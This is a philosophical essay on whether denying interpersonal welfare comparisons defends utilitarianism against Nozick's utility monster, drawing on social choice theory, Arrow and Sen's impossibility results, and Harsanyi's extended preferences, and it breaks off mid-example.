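# Denying interpersonal welfare comparisons as a defence against utility monsters

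## What must be comparable for the utility monster's claim to succeed?

A utility monster is a hypothetical being that gains far more welfare from resources than others lose by giving them up. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Robert Nozick introduced the idea in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. If such a being existed, total welfare would seem to be highest when it had everything and everyone else had nothing. Chappell notes in *Negative Utility Monsters* that many people regard this as a damning counterexample to utilitarianism.

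The objection assumes that someone could compare the monster's gain with another being's loss and tell which is larger. This is an interpersonal comparison of welfare. In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) reports that the orthodox view in economics is that such comparisons have no empirical meaning. This suggests a defence of utilitarianism: if nobody can compare the monster's gains with other people's losses, nobody can show that the monster should have everything. Another defence allows the comparisons but fits every being's welfare to a scale of the same length, so that none can count for more than another. To judge either defence, it helps to know which comparison the monster's claim depends on.

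### Nozick's argument

Nozick gives the utility monster two sentences in a discussion of how humans should treat animals. Just before them, he describes how a utilitarian would count animals. The utilitarian draws a table with a row for each policy and a column for each living being, and writes in each cell the utility (by which Nozick means net pleasure, or happiness) that the policy would bring to that being. The utilitarian then adds up each row and chooses the policy with the highest sum. Every column counts once, whether it belongs to a person or a cow, but a being with less capacity for pleasure will have smaller numbers in its column and will affect the result less. A utility monster is a being whose column holds enormous numbers. Nozick adds that humans might be "utility devourers" in relation to animals, always gaining more from an animal's sacrifice than the animal loses.

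His argument has five steps:

1. The right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare.
2. Whenever others give up resources to the monster, it gains more welfare than they lose.
3. So total welfare is greatest when the monster has everything.
4. So it is right to give the monster everything.
5. But it is not right to give the monster everything.

Nozick concludes that utilitarianism is false. A utilitarian could instead accept the monster's claim and deny step 5. The defences discussed here challenge step 2, which I call the gains premise.

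Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the monster is a "deep impossibility", because its life would have to be millions of times as good as the best life anyone knows to outweigh billions of people on starvation rations. Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, replies that the monster does not need a good life. Suppose A and B share a cake. Each extra slice raises A's welfare much more than B's, so total welfare is highest when A has nearly all of it. If we subtract a large constant from A's welfare at every size of slice, so that A is worse off than B, the division that maximises total welfare stays the same, and A still gets nearly all the cake.

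Nor does it help that the others are numerous. Each crumb comes off one particular person's plate, so the monster only has to win a series of one-on-one contests. In Ponthiere's notation, with X for the whole cake, the monster M takes everything if U_M′(X) > U_j′(0) for every other person j. In words, the last crumb adds more to the monster's welfare than a first crumb would add to anyone else's. The monster's gain per crumb need not exceed the combined gains of a billion people. (This assumes that each further crumb adds less than the one before.)

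### Levels and units

The cake example separates two kinds of comparison. A level comparison is a judgement that one being is better or worse off than another. A unit comparison is a judgement that one being's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives both a formal definition, writing W_i(x) for the welfare of individual i in outcome x:

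- Level comparison: W_i(x) ≥ W_j(y).
- Unit comparison: (W_i(x₁) − W_i(y₁)) / (W_j(x₂) − W_j(y₂)) = λ, for some number λ.

Someone could be able to compare how well off two people are without being able to compare how much each would gain from a resource. For example, an aid worker may be sure that a refugee is worse off than a shopkeeper but have no idea which of them would benefit more from a radio.

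List counts a welfare comparison as meaningful only if it stays true or stays false under every change of numbers that leaves the underlying facts alone. The same test applies to temperature. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" can be true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit, so it isn't a fact about the weather. "Today's rise was twice yesterday's rise" gets the same answer on both scales.

If welfare is ordinal, the numbers assigned to a being's outcomes show only their order from worse to better. Any change to the numbers that keeps this order preserves all the information, and the size of a gain has no meaning, even within one life. If welfare is cardinal, the relative sizes of a being's own gains and losses are meaningful, so the only changes that preserve the information are multiplying all of that being's numbers by a positive constant and adding a constant to them all. Under either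 assumption, comparing one being's numbers with another's requires a further restriction, which the table sets out.

| Information about welfare | Harmless changes | Level comparisons between beings | Unit comparisons between beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal only | A different order-preserving stretch for each being | No | No |
| Cardinal only | a·W + b, with a different a and b for each being | No | No |
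| Ordinal, with comparable levels | The same order-preserving stretch for all | Yes | No |
| Cardinal, with comparable units | a·W + b, with the same a for all but a different b for each | No | Yes |
| Cardinal, with both | a·W + b, with the same a and b for all | Yes | Yes |

Utilitarianism needs only the comparability in the fourth row, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) explain in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*. In a society of two, a change is an improvement if one person gains more than the other loses, whoever was better off to begin with. To compare two outcomes, a utilitarian adds up everyone's gains and losses between them. Each being's constant b appears in both outcomes and cancels. A shared multiplier a changes every gain and loss in the same proportion, so the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. But if each being can have its own multiplier, the ranking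 can reverse.

Maximin, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of whoever is worst off, requires comparisons of welfare levels but not of units. Under maximin, a monster that already lives well has no special claim to more resources, however much it would enjoy them. The utilitarian version of the monster's claim, by contrast, depends on unit comparisons.

### Rescaling the monster

The standard source of cardinal numbers in economics is von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, a set of numbers that represents one agent's preferences over gambles. Suppose the monster prefers a feast to a snack and a snack to nothing. An observer assigns 0 to nothing and 1,000 to the feast, then offers the monster a choice between a certain snack and a gamble that yields the feast with probability p and otherwise nothing. If the monster is indifferent when p is 0.3, the snack gets 300. If the monster's preferences are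 consistent in certain ways, the observer can assign a number to every other outcome by the same method.

The observer chose the 0 and the 1,000 arbitrarily. With 0 and 10 instead, the snack would get 3, and the numbers would predict exactly the same behaviour. More generally, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. The agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, and the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the ranking of gambles stays the same.

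Suppose that a resource can go either to the monster, raising its utility from 0 to 1,000, or to ten humans, raising each of theirs from 0 to 10. The monster would gain 1,000 and the humans 100 in total, so giving it the resource produces more utility. But dividing all the monster's utilities by 100 would represent its preferences equally well, because it would still want the same things and take the same gambles. On that scale the monster would gain only 10 while the humans would still gain 100, so giving them the resource would produce more utility.

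Adding a constant to the monster's numbers has no such effect. A monster that rises from −5,000 to −4,000 still gains 1,000, which is Ponthiere's point about levels again. The result depends on the multiplier, which sets the exchange rate, meaning the number of human units of welfare that equal one monster unit. Adding the original numbers assumes a rate of 1. Dividing the monster's numbers by 100 first makes the rate 0.01. The two sides tie at a rate of 0.1.

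Multiplying the monster's scale by 100 is equally legitimate, and then it wins by 100,000 to 100, so the example does not show that the monster loses. It shows that the preferences of all eleven beings, even described in full, do not determine the exchange rate between their scales. The same is true among humans. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob. If the gains premise is true, something besides preferences over gambles has to make it true.

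### What a unit of welfare would be

Whether there is any such thing depends partly on what welfare is, and philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. A unit of welfare would be a certain intensity of pleasure lasting for a certain time, say a minute. If intensity is a real quantity, dividing the monster's numbers by 100 and leaving the humans' alone would be a mistake, like comparing one person's height in feet with another's in metres. Hedonists still have difficulty making the comparison because each being feels only its own pleasures, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards comparisons as harder to justify on this theory than on the other two.

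Preference theorists hold that welfare is the satisfaction of a being's preferences. A unit of welfare would be some fraction of the distance between two outcomes in that being's own ranking, such as a hundredth of the gap between its worst and best outcomes. Rescaling causes the most trouble here, because nothing in the theory determines which distance in the monster's ranking corresponds to a given distance in a human's, unless the theorist adds a rule for matching them.

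On objective-list theories, welfare consists in having goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whose value does not depend wholly on a being's attitudes to them. A unit of welfare might be a year of close friendship, with weights for converting the other goods into it. If the same list and weights apply to everyone, so does the unit. The dispute would then be over the weights and whether a monster's friendships are the same sort of thing as a human's.

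### Super-beneficiaries

The monster began as a thought experiment, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that people may one day be able to build something like it. They discuss digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may be copied from a human brain or designed from scratch. They find the word "monster" pejorative and use "super-beneficiary" instead, which they define as "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They distinguish a super-beneficiary, which may have the same moral status as anyone else, from a super-patient, whose interests deserve extra weight because its moral status is higher than a human's.

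They describe how such a being could be created on each theory of welfare. For hedonists, they observe that evolution gave humans pleasure sparingly and made it fade through boredom and tolerance, and that designers could leave out those limits. On an objective list theory, a digital mind could pursue ever more elaborate projects without tiring. For preference theorists, designers could create minds whose preferences are superhumanly strong or trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that someone press a certain red button at least once.

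Shulman and Bostrom hesitate over this last suggestion, for the reason the worked example shows. On the von Neumann-Morgenstern construction, a preference's strength is defined only relative to the same agent's other preferences. A mind can want one thing a thousand times as much as another, but they write that saying it wants something a thousand times as much as a human does requires additional structure to put the two on a common scale. I think the red button raises the same problem, though they treat it as the straightforward case. Pressing the button clearly satisfies the mind completely, but weighing that satisfaction against a human's disappointment still requires a common unit.

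Some other arguments for the utility monster's claim need a less precise exchange rate between human and digital welfare. For example, an energy budget might be able to sustain either one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year. The digital minds would get 120 months of life in total, so they have the stronger utilitarian claim as long as one of their months is worth more than 1/120 of a human month. A rough estimate might settle that, but someone who thinks there is no exchange rate would reject even a rough estimate.

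### Two ways to reject the gains premise

The two defences are easy to confuse because both start from the fact that each being's unit is arbitrary, but they use that fact differently.

The first holds that there is no fact about how many human units equal one of the monster's, so it is not true that the monster gains more than the humans lose, or that it gains less. In the example, there is no total across the monster and the humans, so neither way of using the resource produces a greater one.

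The second approach uses a rule to set the exchange rate between beings' welfare scales. MacAskill and colleagues call such rules normalization methods. The best known is the zero-one rule, which sets each being's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Relative utilitarianism then ranks outcomes by the sum of the rescaled numbers. If 0 and 1,000 are the monster's worst and best, and 0 and 10 are each human's, the monster gains 1 and the humans gain 10 between them, so there is a total and it favours the humans. Dividing the monster's scale by 100 had the same effect because it made the monster's range as long as a human's.

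A person cannot consistently deny all interpersonal welfare comparisons and also accept the zero-one rule as a measure of how much welfare each being has. Used that way, the rule implies that the monster's best outcome is exactly as far above its worst as a human's is, which is itself a bold interpersonal comparison. Someone who denies all such comparisons could still adopt the rule as a fair procedure, just as a country gives every adult one vote without assuming that they all care equally about the result. But the rule would then need a moral argument for treating the beings alike, and the arbitrariness of utility units does not provide one.

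## Does denying comparability remove the monster's claim?

Long before Nozick invented the utility monster, economists denied that anyone can compare two people's welfare. Some of their arguments show at most that nobody could know whether the monster gains more than other people lose, while others imply that there is no fact about this. The difference matters to a utilitarian who uses the denial as a defence against the monster.

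### Grounds for denial

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that people can know their own satisfactions by introspection but cannot look into anyone else's mind. He concluded, in a passage that List quotes, that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people".

The nineteenth-century economist W. S. Jevons had made the same point by describing something very like a utility monster. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another, but that if all their feelings differed in the same ratio, nobody would ever discover the difference. List uses this as a test case, imagining two people who make the same choices and show the same physiological responses to everything. The natural hypothesis is that they feel the same. A rival hypothesis is that one of them is a utility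 monster, who feels every pleasure and pain a thousand times as strongly. A person weighs each pleasure only against their own other pleasures and pains, so multiplying them all by a thousand changes no choice. The rival hypothesis looks less economical, but if Jevons is right, it fits the evidence equally well.

This argument matters most to hedonists. In *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, Barta (2024) objects that some values are objective and seem comparable. He adds that designers might build an artificial agent whose mind anyone could inspect.

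In 1951, Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory of how to combine individual preferences into a social ranking, made the stronger claim that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". He also thought that measuring a single person's utility had no meaning relevant to welfare comparisons, so he used only each person's ranking of outcomes.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman applied this to the monster in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). Suppose welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, and the monster prefers three slices of cake to two, two to one, and one to none. If its utilities are ordinal, an observer can number the outcomes from no slices to three as 0, 1, 2 and 3, or equally well as 0, 1, 2 and 1,000. The third slice adds 1 on the first numbering and 998 on the second, so even the claim that it does more for the monster than the second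 slice has no content. Hausman writes, in a passage that Barta quotes, that "utility differences are arbitrary", and this is so even without comparing people. The claim that the monster always gains more than others lose is therefore incoherent on an ordinal scale.

Preferences over gambles would show how large the monster's gains are relative to one another. Hausman replies that "cardinality doesn't resurrect the monster either", because he thinks the zero-one rule would then be the only correct way to make comparisons between people.

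Hausman concluded that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. He did not recommend that ethics do without comparisons. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub's 1996 reply to Hausman's paper of the same title, summarises Hausman's argument: the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences, the rule is unfair, and a theory of welfare that permits no ethically acceptable comparisons is untenable. A utilitarian who uses this argument against the monster is therefore relying on a theory of welfare that Hausman rejected. Weintraub holds that Hausman's arguments for the zero-one rule fail, and that his demand for acceptable comparisons would also undermine other plausible theories of welfare.

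### Unknown, false or neither

List distinguishes two ways evidence can fail to settle a comparison. A statement is underdetermined if it fits the evidence but an incompatible statement does too. It is also indeterminate if no independent fact makes either statement correct.

Robbins and Jevons give reasons to think that the evidence does not settle the gains premise (the claim that the monster gains more than others lose). Someone who believes that pleasure has a real intensity can accept everything they say about evidence and still hold that the premise is either true or false. Arrow's conclusion requires a further assumption, for example that a claim about welfare is meaningless unless some observation could bear on it.

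| "The monster gains more than the others lose" | "The others lose at least as much as the monster gains" | What a utilitarian should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | Feed the monster |
| False | True | No duty to feed it, and a duty to refuse if the others lose more |
| True or false, but nobody knows which | False or true, but nobody knows which | Depends on how likely each is |
| Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false | Nothing |

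The defence that denies comparability relies on the last row. A utilitarian might prefer the second row because it could provide a reason to reject the monster's claim, but saying that the others lose at least as much requires an interpersonal comparison.

If we call a comparison false whenever no fact supports it, then "the monster gains more" is false. But "the others lose more" and "the gain equals the loss" are also false, so the utilitarian still has no reason to refuse the monster's claim.

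### Stretching one being's scale

Social choice theorists turn the denial of comparability into a test for moral rules. Under this test, which *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) calls informational invariance, a rule must rank outcomes the same way when the numbers change but the facts about welfare do not. If utilities are cardinal but nobody can compare them between beings, an observer may stretch or shift the monster's scale and leave everyone else's alone. A rule passes the test only if its ranking stays the same.

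The utilitarian sum fails the test. In the earlier example, dividing the monster's utilities by 100 reversed the verdict, and rescaling can do the same whatever the sizes of the gains and losses. Suppose a takeover would give the monster a gain of g and the others a total loss of l. If we multiply the monster's utilities by k, the takeover raises the sum when kg > l and lowers it when kg < l, and k can be any positive number. So the sum passes the test only where nobody's interests conflict.

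Many of utilitarianism's rivals fail the test too. Maximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of whoever is worst off, and adding 5,000 to the monster's numbers can change who that is. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert 2004) defines a range of rules that includes the utilitarian sum, maximin and several compromises between them. When utilities are ordinal and not comparable, the only rules in this range that pass the test follow one individual's welfare and ignore everyone else's.

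### A dictator, but which one?

That result is an instance of a theorem that Arrow published in 1951 for ordinal utilities. As Blackorby and Bossert report, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the conclusion stays the same if utilities are cardinal, so long as nobody can compare them between beings. The theorem concerns any rule that takes everyone's utilities and produces a ranking of outcomes. It assumes at least three outcomes and a finite number of beings, at least two, and it imposes five conditions:

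- The rule works for every possible pattern of utilities.
- It ranks every pair of outcomes, possibly as equal, and does so consistently: if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- If everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, the rule ranks that outcome higher. This is the weak Pareto principle.
- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on how well off each being is in those two.
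- Stretching or shifting one being's scale leaves the ranking unchanged.

Every rule that meets these conditions is a dictatorship in a technical sense. Whenever one particular being, the dictator, is better off in one outcome than in another, the rule ranks the first outcome higher, however much worse off everyone else is.

It may seem odd that cardinal utilities are no help, since they contain more information than ordinal ones. But consider the takeover and the exclusion of the monster by themselves. The monster's utilities are 1,000 and 0. By stretching and shifting the scale, an observer can turn those into 1 and 0, or 4 and 3, or any other two numbers in the same order. All that survives is that the monster is better off in the takeover. To learn more, a rule would have to consult some third outcome, and the fourth condition forbids that. (The zero-one rule escapes the theorem by consulting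 each being's best and worst outcomes, and the Nash product, which multiplies everyone's gains, by consulting a starting point.)

A case with only the monster and one human shows how the dictator arises. Suppose a rule ranks the takeover above the exclusion, although the human is worse off in the takeover. A third option, a famine, would be worse for both than the exclusion.

1. The rule ranks the takeover above the exclusion. It must do so however small the monster's gain and however large the human's loss, because only the directions of the changes count.
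2. Both beings are better off in the exclusion than in the famine, so the rule ranks the exclusion above the famine.
3. By consistency, the rule ranks the takeover above the famine.
4. Nothing so far settles whether the human prefers the takeover or the famine, and the ranking of those two cannot depend on the exclusion. So the takeover ranks above the famine whenever the monster is better off in it, whatever happens to the human.

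The same argument works for other outcomes, so the monster has the same control over every pair. If the rule had ranked the exclusion above the takeover, the same steps would have shown that the human was the dictator.

The theorem does not identify the dictator, so the monster could be the dictator. It would then have a stronger claim than Nozick's monster, which must gain more from each crumb than somebody else would lose. A dictator would get the last crumb as long as it gained the faintest pleasure, even if a human starved. As Nebel explains, a stronger version of the Pareto principle would add a deputy dictator, whose welfare counts only when the dictator is equally well off either way. The humans would then get whatever the monster had no use for.

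A utilitarian would object that no being should have this kind of priority, and could add the condition that Blackorby and Bossert call anonymity, which says that exchanging two beings' utilities makes an outcome neither better nor worse. But anonymity excludes every possible dictator, including the monster, so no rule then meets all the conditions.

### Counting heads

Nebel accepts that a theorist may deny interpersonal comparisons, but he does not think that doing so commits them to informational invariance. The usual reason for the requirement is that utility numbers have features, such as the size of the unit, that don't correspond to anything in the welfare they represent. Nebel works with the degrees of welfare themselves instead of numbers, so there is no arbitrary unit to change. Replacing one degree of welfare with another is a real change in how well someone's life goes, and a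 rule may respond to it.

Nebel illustrates this with a rule adapted from List's work. The rule assigns each being a special level of welfare and ranks one outcome above another if more beings are above their own special levels in it. If the numbers are equal, the outcome that is better for person 1 ranks higher. If the outcomes are equally good for person 1, the one that is better for person 2 ranks higher, and so on. The rule has no dictator, and it compares each being's welfare only with other degrees of that being's welfare. As an analogy, Nebel notes that one object can be below the boiling point of water and another heavier than the standard kilogram without the first being cooler than the second is heavy.

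List, by contrast, treats a dividing line between positive and negative utility as the basis of a third kind of interpersonal comparison, besides levels and units, because it sorts people into those above the line and those below. He tabulates eight assumptions about utility. Six of them permit a rule that meets Arrow's conditions, and all six allow at least one of these kinds of comparison. On his classification, then, a rule with special levels, such as this dividing line, escapes Arrow's theorem by bringing back some comparability.

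Even if Nebel is right, headcounts do not reliably exclude the monster. Suppose that each of the ten humans has a special level of 5 and the monster has one of 500. Excluding the monster leaves ten beings above their levels, and a takeover leaves one, so exclusion is better. If each human's special level is −1 instead, the humans are still above it in a takeover, where they have 0. A takeover then leaves eleven beings above their levels and exclusion leaves ten, so the takeover is better.

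The verdict therefore depends on where the special levels lie, which the claim that welfare is incomparable does not determine. Nebel allows that their location may be a brute fact about which distributions of welfare are better, and he also thinks there could be good reasons to reject rules that use such levels. The verdict also depends on the order of the tie-break. If the humans' levels were at 5 and the monster were person 1, the monster would get everything except what is needed to keep the humans just above 5.

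### What the Pareto principle leaves open

Another response to Sen's theorem is to drop the requirement that a rule rank every pair of outcomes. The whole rule can then be the strong Pareto principle, under which one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This rule makes no one a dictator, and it passes the invariance test because stretching a being's scale never turns a gain into a loss.

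The Pareto principle does not rank the monster's takeover above its exclusion, or the reverse. The takeover gives the monster 1,000 and each human 0, while exclusion gives the monster 0 and each human 10. Moving from either outcome to the other therefore makes someone worse off.

The principle also does not rank the takeover and exclusion as equally good. If they were equally good, anything better than the takeover would also be better than exclusion. Suppose a small windfall accompanies the takeover, so that the monster has 1,001 and each human has 1. This is better than the takeover alone, since everyone gains. But each human would still have 10 under exclusion, so the principle does not rank the improved takeover above exclusion.

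The same holds for every division of the cake that wastes nothing, provided that each being always wants more. If the humans were full, however, the principle would favour giving the leftovers to the monster, as it would for any being that could still enjoy them. Permitting only changes that leave nobody worse off would stop the monster from taking cake the humans already had, but it would also stop the humans from taking back cake that was already the monster's.

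A utilitarian cannot simply add a verdict against the monster. The famine argument did not assume that the rule ranks every pair of outcomes. In the case with one human, if a rule keeps the other conditions and ranks exclusion above the takeover, it makes the human's welfare decisive everywhere, even where the human would gain almost nothing.

Robbins would not have regarded such gaps as a defect in economics. He discusses a minimum wage that he expects to cause unemployment. If a society thinks that ending very low pay is worth the jobs lost, he argues, an economist has no scientific ground for calling the policy uneconomical. Where people disagree about ends, he thinks no science can settle the matter, and "it is a case of thy blood or mine", or else of live and let live. An economist can leave such questions to ethics, but utilitarianism is supposed to answer them, and whoever holds the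 cake still has to decide what to do with it. Barta objects to the defence on this ground, arguing that people often have to act as though welfare were comparable in order to choose at all.

Denying comparability only partly answers Nozick's argument. Without the gains premise, a utilitarian cannot conclude that total welfare is greatest when the monster has everything, so there is no duty to give it everything. But Nozick's complaint was that giving it everything is not right. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, a utilitarian who could choose only between the takeover and exclusion may do either, because neither is better than the other. Utilitarianism then still permits the sacrifice, and anyone who thinks the sacrifice wrong will still object. If instead an act is right only when it produces the greatest total, neither act is right, because there is no total.

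A utilitarian who wanted to forbid the takeover would have to appeal to something besides the sizes of gains and losses, such as a right to keep one's food or the value of an equal division. These considerations would count against the takeover even if the monster's gains could be compared with everyone else's losses, so they do not depend on denying comparability.

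## What else does ethics lose if welfare cannot be compared?

Denying that welfare can be compared between individuals frees a utilitarian from the duty to give resources to the monster. But the denial also applies to every other case where one being gains and another loses, even when almost everyone is sure who has more at stake.

### Ordinary cases

A doctor has two patients. Bob has a severed artery, is in agony and will probably die without treatment. Jeff has a papercut. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, argue that, other things being equal, the doctor should treat Bob because he has more at stake. Someone who denies all interpersonal comparisons cannot give this reason. The Pareto principle doesn't determine whom to treat first, because each man would be better off if he were. Both men would rather have a papercut than a severed artery, but each is comparing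 two injuries to himself. They could both have this preference even if, as in Jevons's hypothesis, Jeff felt everything a thousand times as strongly as Bob and his papercut hurt more than Bob's severed artery.

The doctor could ask both men to rate their pain from 1 to 10. Fischer and Sebo admit that such ratings are unreliable, since some people overstate their pain and others understate it. But they think the doctor may still do better to use the ratings if the only alternative is to flip a coin. That is plausible if one man really is in more pain and the ratings are imperfect evidence of which one, but if there is no fact about whose pain is worse, Bob's 10 and Jeff's 1 are no better than a coin flip for finding out.

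Ethics would also lose historical judgements about welfare. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, treat it as obvious that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. They add that the gap between them was larger than the gap between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and one who doesn't. The first judgement compares levels of welfare, and the second compares units.

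Redistribution to the poor usually relies on unit comparisons. Each person may benefit less from an extra pound as they get richer, but this only compares gains within one life. It does not show that a banker loses less from a tax than a cleaner gains from it, because the banker might be a utility monster. Robbins was attacking this argument for redistribution when he denied that we can compare different people's satisfactions. Private charity relies on the same comparisons. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes a man, Donald, who gives $5 to a charity that provides mosquito nets because he believes he will lose far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. His belief is not true if welfare is incomparable between people.

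Fischer and Sebo also replace Bob with a dog, Rob, who has the same injury, and find it plausible that a medical professional should still prioritise Rob over Jeff. Humans kill billions of captive animals and trillions of wild ones for food each year, and Fischer and Sebo want policymakers to weigh such harms against the benefits to humans. Without comparisons between species, nobody can say whether a hen loses more from life in a cage than shoppers gain from cheaper eggs. The denial therefore also blocks the argument for sacrificing animals to humans, whom Nozick imagined as "utility devourers".

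### Other theories of distribution

Rejecting utilitarianism would not avoid these losses. Sevilla (2009) argues in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* that any reasonable theory of distributive justice gives some weight to promoting people's well-being. Because resources are scarce, whoever applies the theory must decide whose well-being comes first.

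Egalitarianism about welfare, like maximin, requires comparing people's welfare levels, since calling two people "equally well off" compares their levels. An egalitarian who says that one inequality is larger than another must also compare the sizes of the gaps.

Prioritarians hold that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. They need level comparisons to tell who is worse off and unit comparisons to tell how large each gain is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the best outcome has the highest sum of W^r, where W is a person's welfare and r is a number between 0 and 1. If r is ½, this is a sum of square roots.

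Suppose that a prioritarian ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's welfare, and that a refugee's welfare is 4 and a shopkeeper's is 100. Raising the refugee to 9 adds 1 to the sum (√9 − √4), and so does raising the shopkeeper to 121 (√121 − √100), so a gain of 5 for the refugee counts as much as a gain of 21 for the shopkeeper. But if each person's unit is arbitrary, an observer may multiply the shopkeeper's numbers by 4, and then the shopkeeper's gain counts twice as much as the refugee's. Adding the same constant to everyone's numbers also changes the comparison. If we add 96 to all of the original numbers, the refugee's gain adds about 0.25 to the sum and the shopkeeper's about 0.73. This kind of prioritarian therefore also needs a meaningful zero, unlike a utilitarian who ranks outcomes for a fixed population.

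Some theories, such as Nozick's, lose less. He held that a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings justly, however well or badly off it leaves them. But respecting property does not settle which patient a doctor should treat with her own bandages.

### Value judgements, resources and needs

Someone who denies that welfare can be compared between people could keep the ordinary verdicts but reinterpret them. Robbins accepted that people compare one another's satisfactions, but he treated these comparisons as value judgements with no scientific content. On this view, someone who says that Bob has more at stake is judging that Bob's interests should count for more, rather than reporting a fact about two minds.

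The doctor can then still treat Bob first, but she can't explain her decision by saying that he would lose more, because this only restates her view that he should come first. A utilitarian also can't add up welfare until somebody decides how much each being should count. If someone judges that the monster's pleasures should count a thousand times as much as a human's, no fact about welfare makes that judgement wrong.

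Another reply is that people who seem to compare welfare are really comparing resources, health or needs. An observer can check that Bob is losing blood and Jeff is not, or that Victoria had palaces, physicians and her freedom, without knowing what any of them thought or felt.

Whether a monster could make a claim in these terms depends on what replaces welfare. If everyone should have an equal share of resources, the monster gets the same share as anyone else, however much it enjoys cake. Comparing resources also avoids the question, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of whether it is fair to treat someone who is content with cheap food as no better off than someone whom only caviar satisfies. But a strictly equal share gives someone who needs a wheelchair no more than someone who can walk.

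The monster can still have a claim to everything if health replaces welfare as the measure. If hospitals aimed to produce as many years of healthy life as possible, and a dose of medicine gave a human one more year and the monster a thousand, the monster would have a claim to all the medicine, even though nobody had compared any feelings. Giving priority to the sickest would exclude a healthy monster, but a monster that improved slightly with each dose and remained sicker than everyone else would still get all the medicine.

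These measures also leave out how people feel about their lives, which people care about when they compare lives. Sevilla argues that income, education, health and legal rights are only contingently related to those feelings. Two sisters might have the same salary, physical health and rights, while one is in despair and the other is content. Most people would say that the contented sister is better off, so they must be comparing something other than resources.

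### Preferences about being someone else

The economist John Harsanyi tried to recover welfare comparisons from extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. For example, someone might prefer being Jeff with a papercut to being Bob with a severed artery.

Some philosophers doubt that such preferences make sense, since nobody could turn out to be somebody else. Greaves and Lederman reply that people can prefer things they know to be out of reach, as a sick person can prefer to be well without expecting to recover. They add that a madman called Heimson can believe that he is David Hume, and whatever explains how he can believe this should also explain how he could prefer to be Hume.

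If everyone would rather be Jeff than Bob, a preference theorist can say that Jeff is better off. Extended preferences over gambles would also provide unit comparisons. Consider two gambles, each of which offers an even chance of being the monster (M) and of being a human (H). In one gamble the monster has a cake, and in the other the human has it. A person prefers the gamble in which the monster has the cake if

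½U(M, cake) + ½U(H, none) > ½U(M, none) + ½U(H, cake),

which is equivalent to

U(M, cake) − U(M, none) > U(H, cake) − U(H, none).

In the lower line, the monster gains more from the cake than the human would. Rescaling can't reverse this comparison, because all four numbers represent one person's preferences and share a unit. So if everyone had the same extended preferences, Harsanyi's method could establish that Bob has more at stake than Jeff, but it could also establish that the monster has more at stake than the human.

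In practice, people's extended preferences seem to differ. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) says he would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and working conditions, than a financial adviser with the values and working conditions of an adviser. He expects an adviser would prefer the reverse.

Harsanyi thought that such disagreements would disappear if the two lives were fully described. He argued that every difference in preference has causes, such as genes and upbringing, and that the same psychological laws apply to everyone. So if the descriptions included these causes, he concluded, everyone would rank the two lives the same way.

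Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects, the things that the preference is about. In one of his examples, a person cares more about comfort (c) and less about excitement (e) as they age. At age t, this formula represents their preferences:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

If c is 100, e is 10 and the logarithms are to base 10, U rises from 1.25 at age 25 to 1.5 at age 50. Dividing U by t/100 gives another formula that represents the same preferences at every age, but its value falls from 5 to 3. The rise in U therefore doesn't show that the person is better off at 50. Both formulas show only how age affects the person's choices between comfort and excitement, not whether they would rather be 25 or 50.

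Harsanyi's psychological laws might predict the preferences that any upbringing would produce, but they give a separate ranking for each upbringing, not a common one. Even if Broome includes his own upbringing in the description of the academic life and the adviser's upbringing in the description of the adviser's life, he will still compare the two lives using the values his own upbringing gave him.

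### Combining different preferences

A preference theorist could accept that extended preferences differ and look for a way to combine them. Greaves and Lederman argue that preference theorists then face a trilemma. Their example concerns Olga, who values academic life, and Neil, who values banking. Olga may think so little of banking that she would rather be Neil as an academic than Neil as a banker, even if she had his tastes. Neil may likewise prefer being Olga as a banker to being Olga as an academic. Suppose that they are the only two people and rank the four possible lives from best to worst as follows:

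- **Olga's ranking:** Neil as an academic, Olga as an academic, Olga as a banker, Neil as a banker.
- **Neil's ranking:** Olga as a banker, Neil as a banker, Neil as an academic, Olga as an academic.

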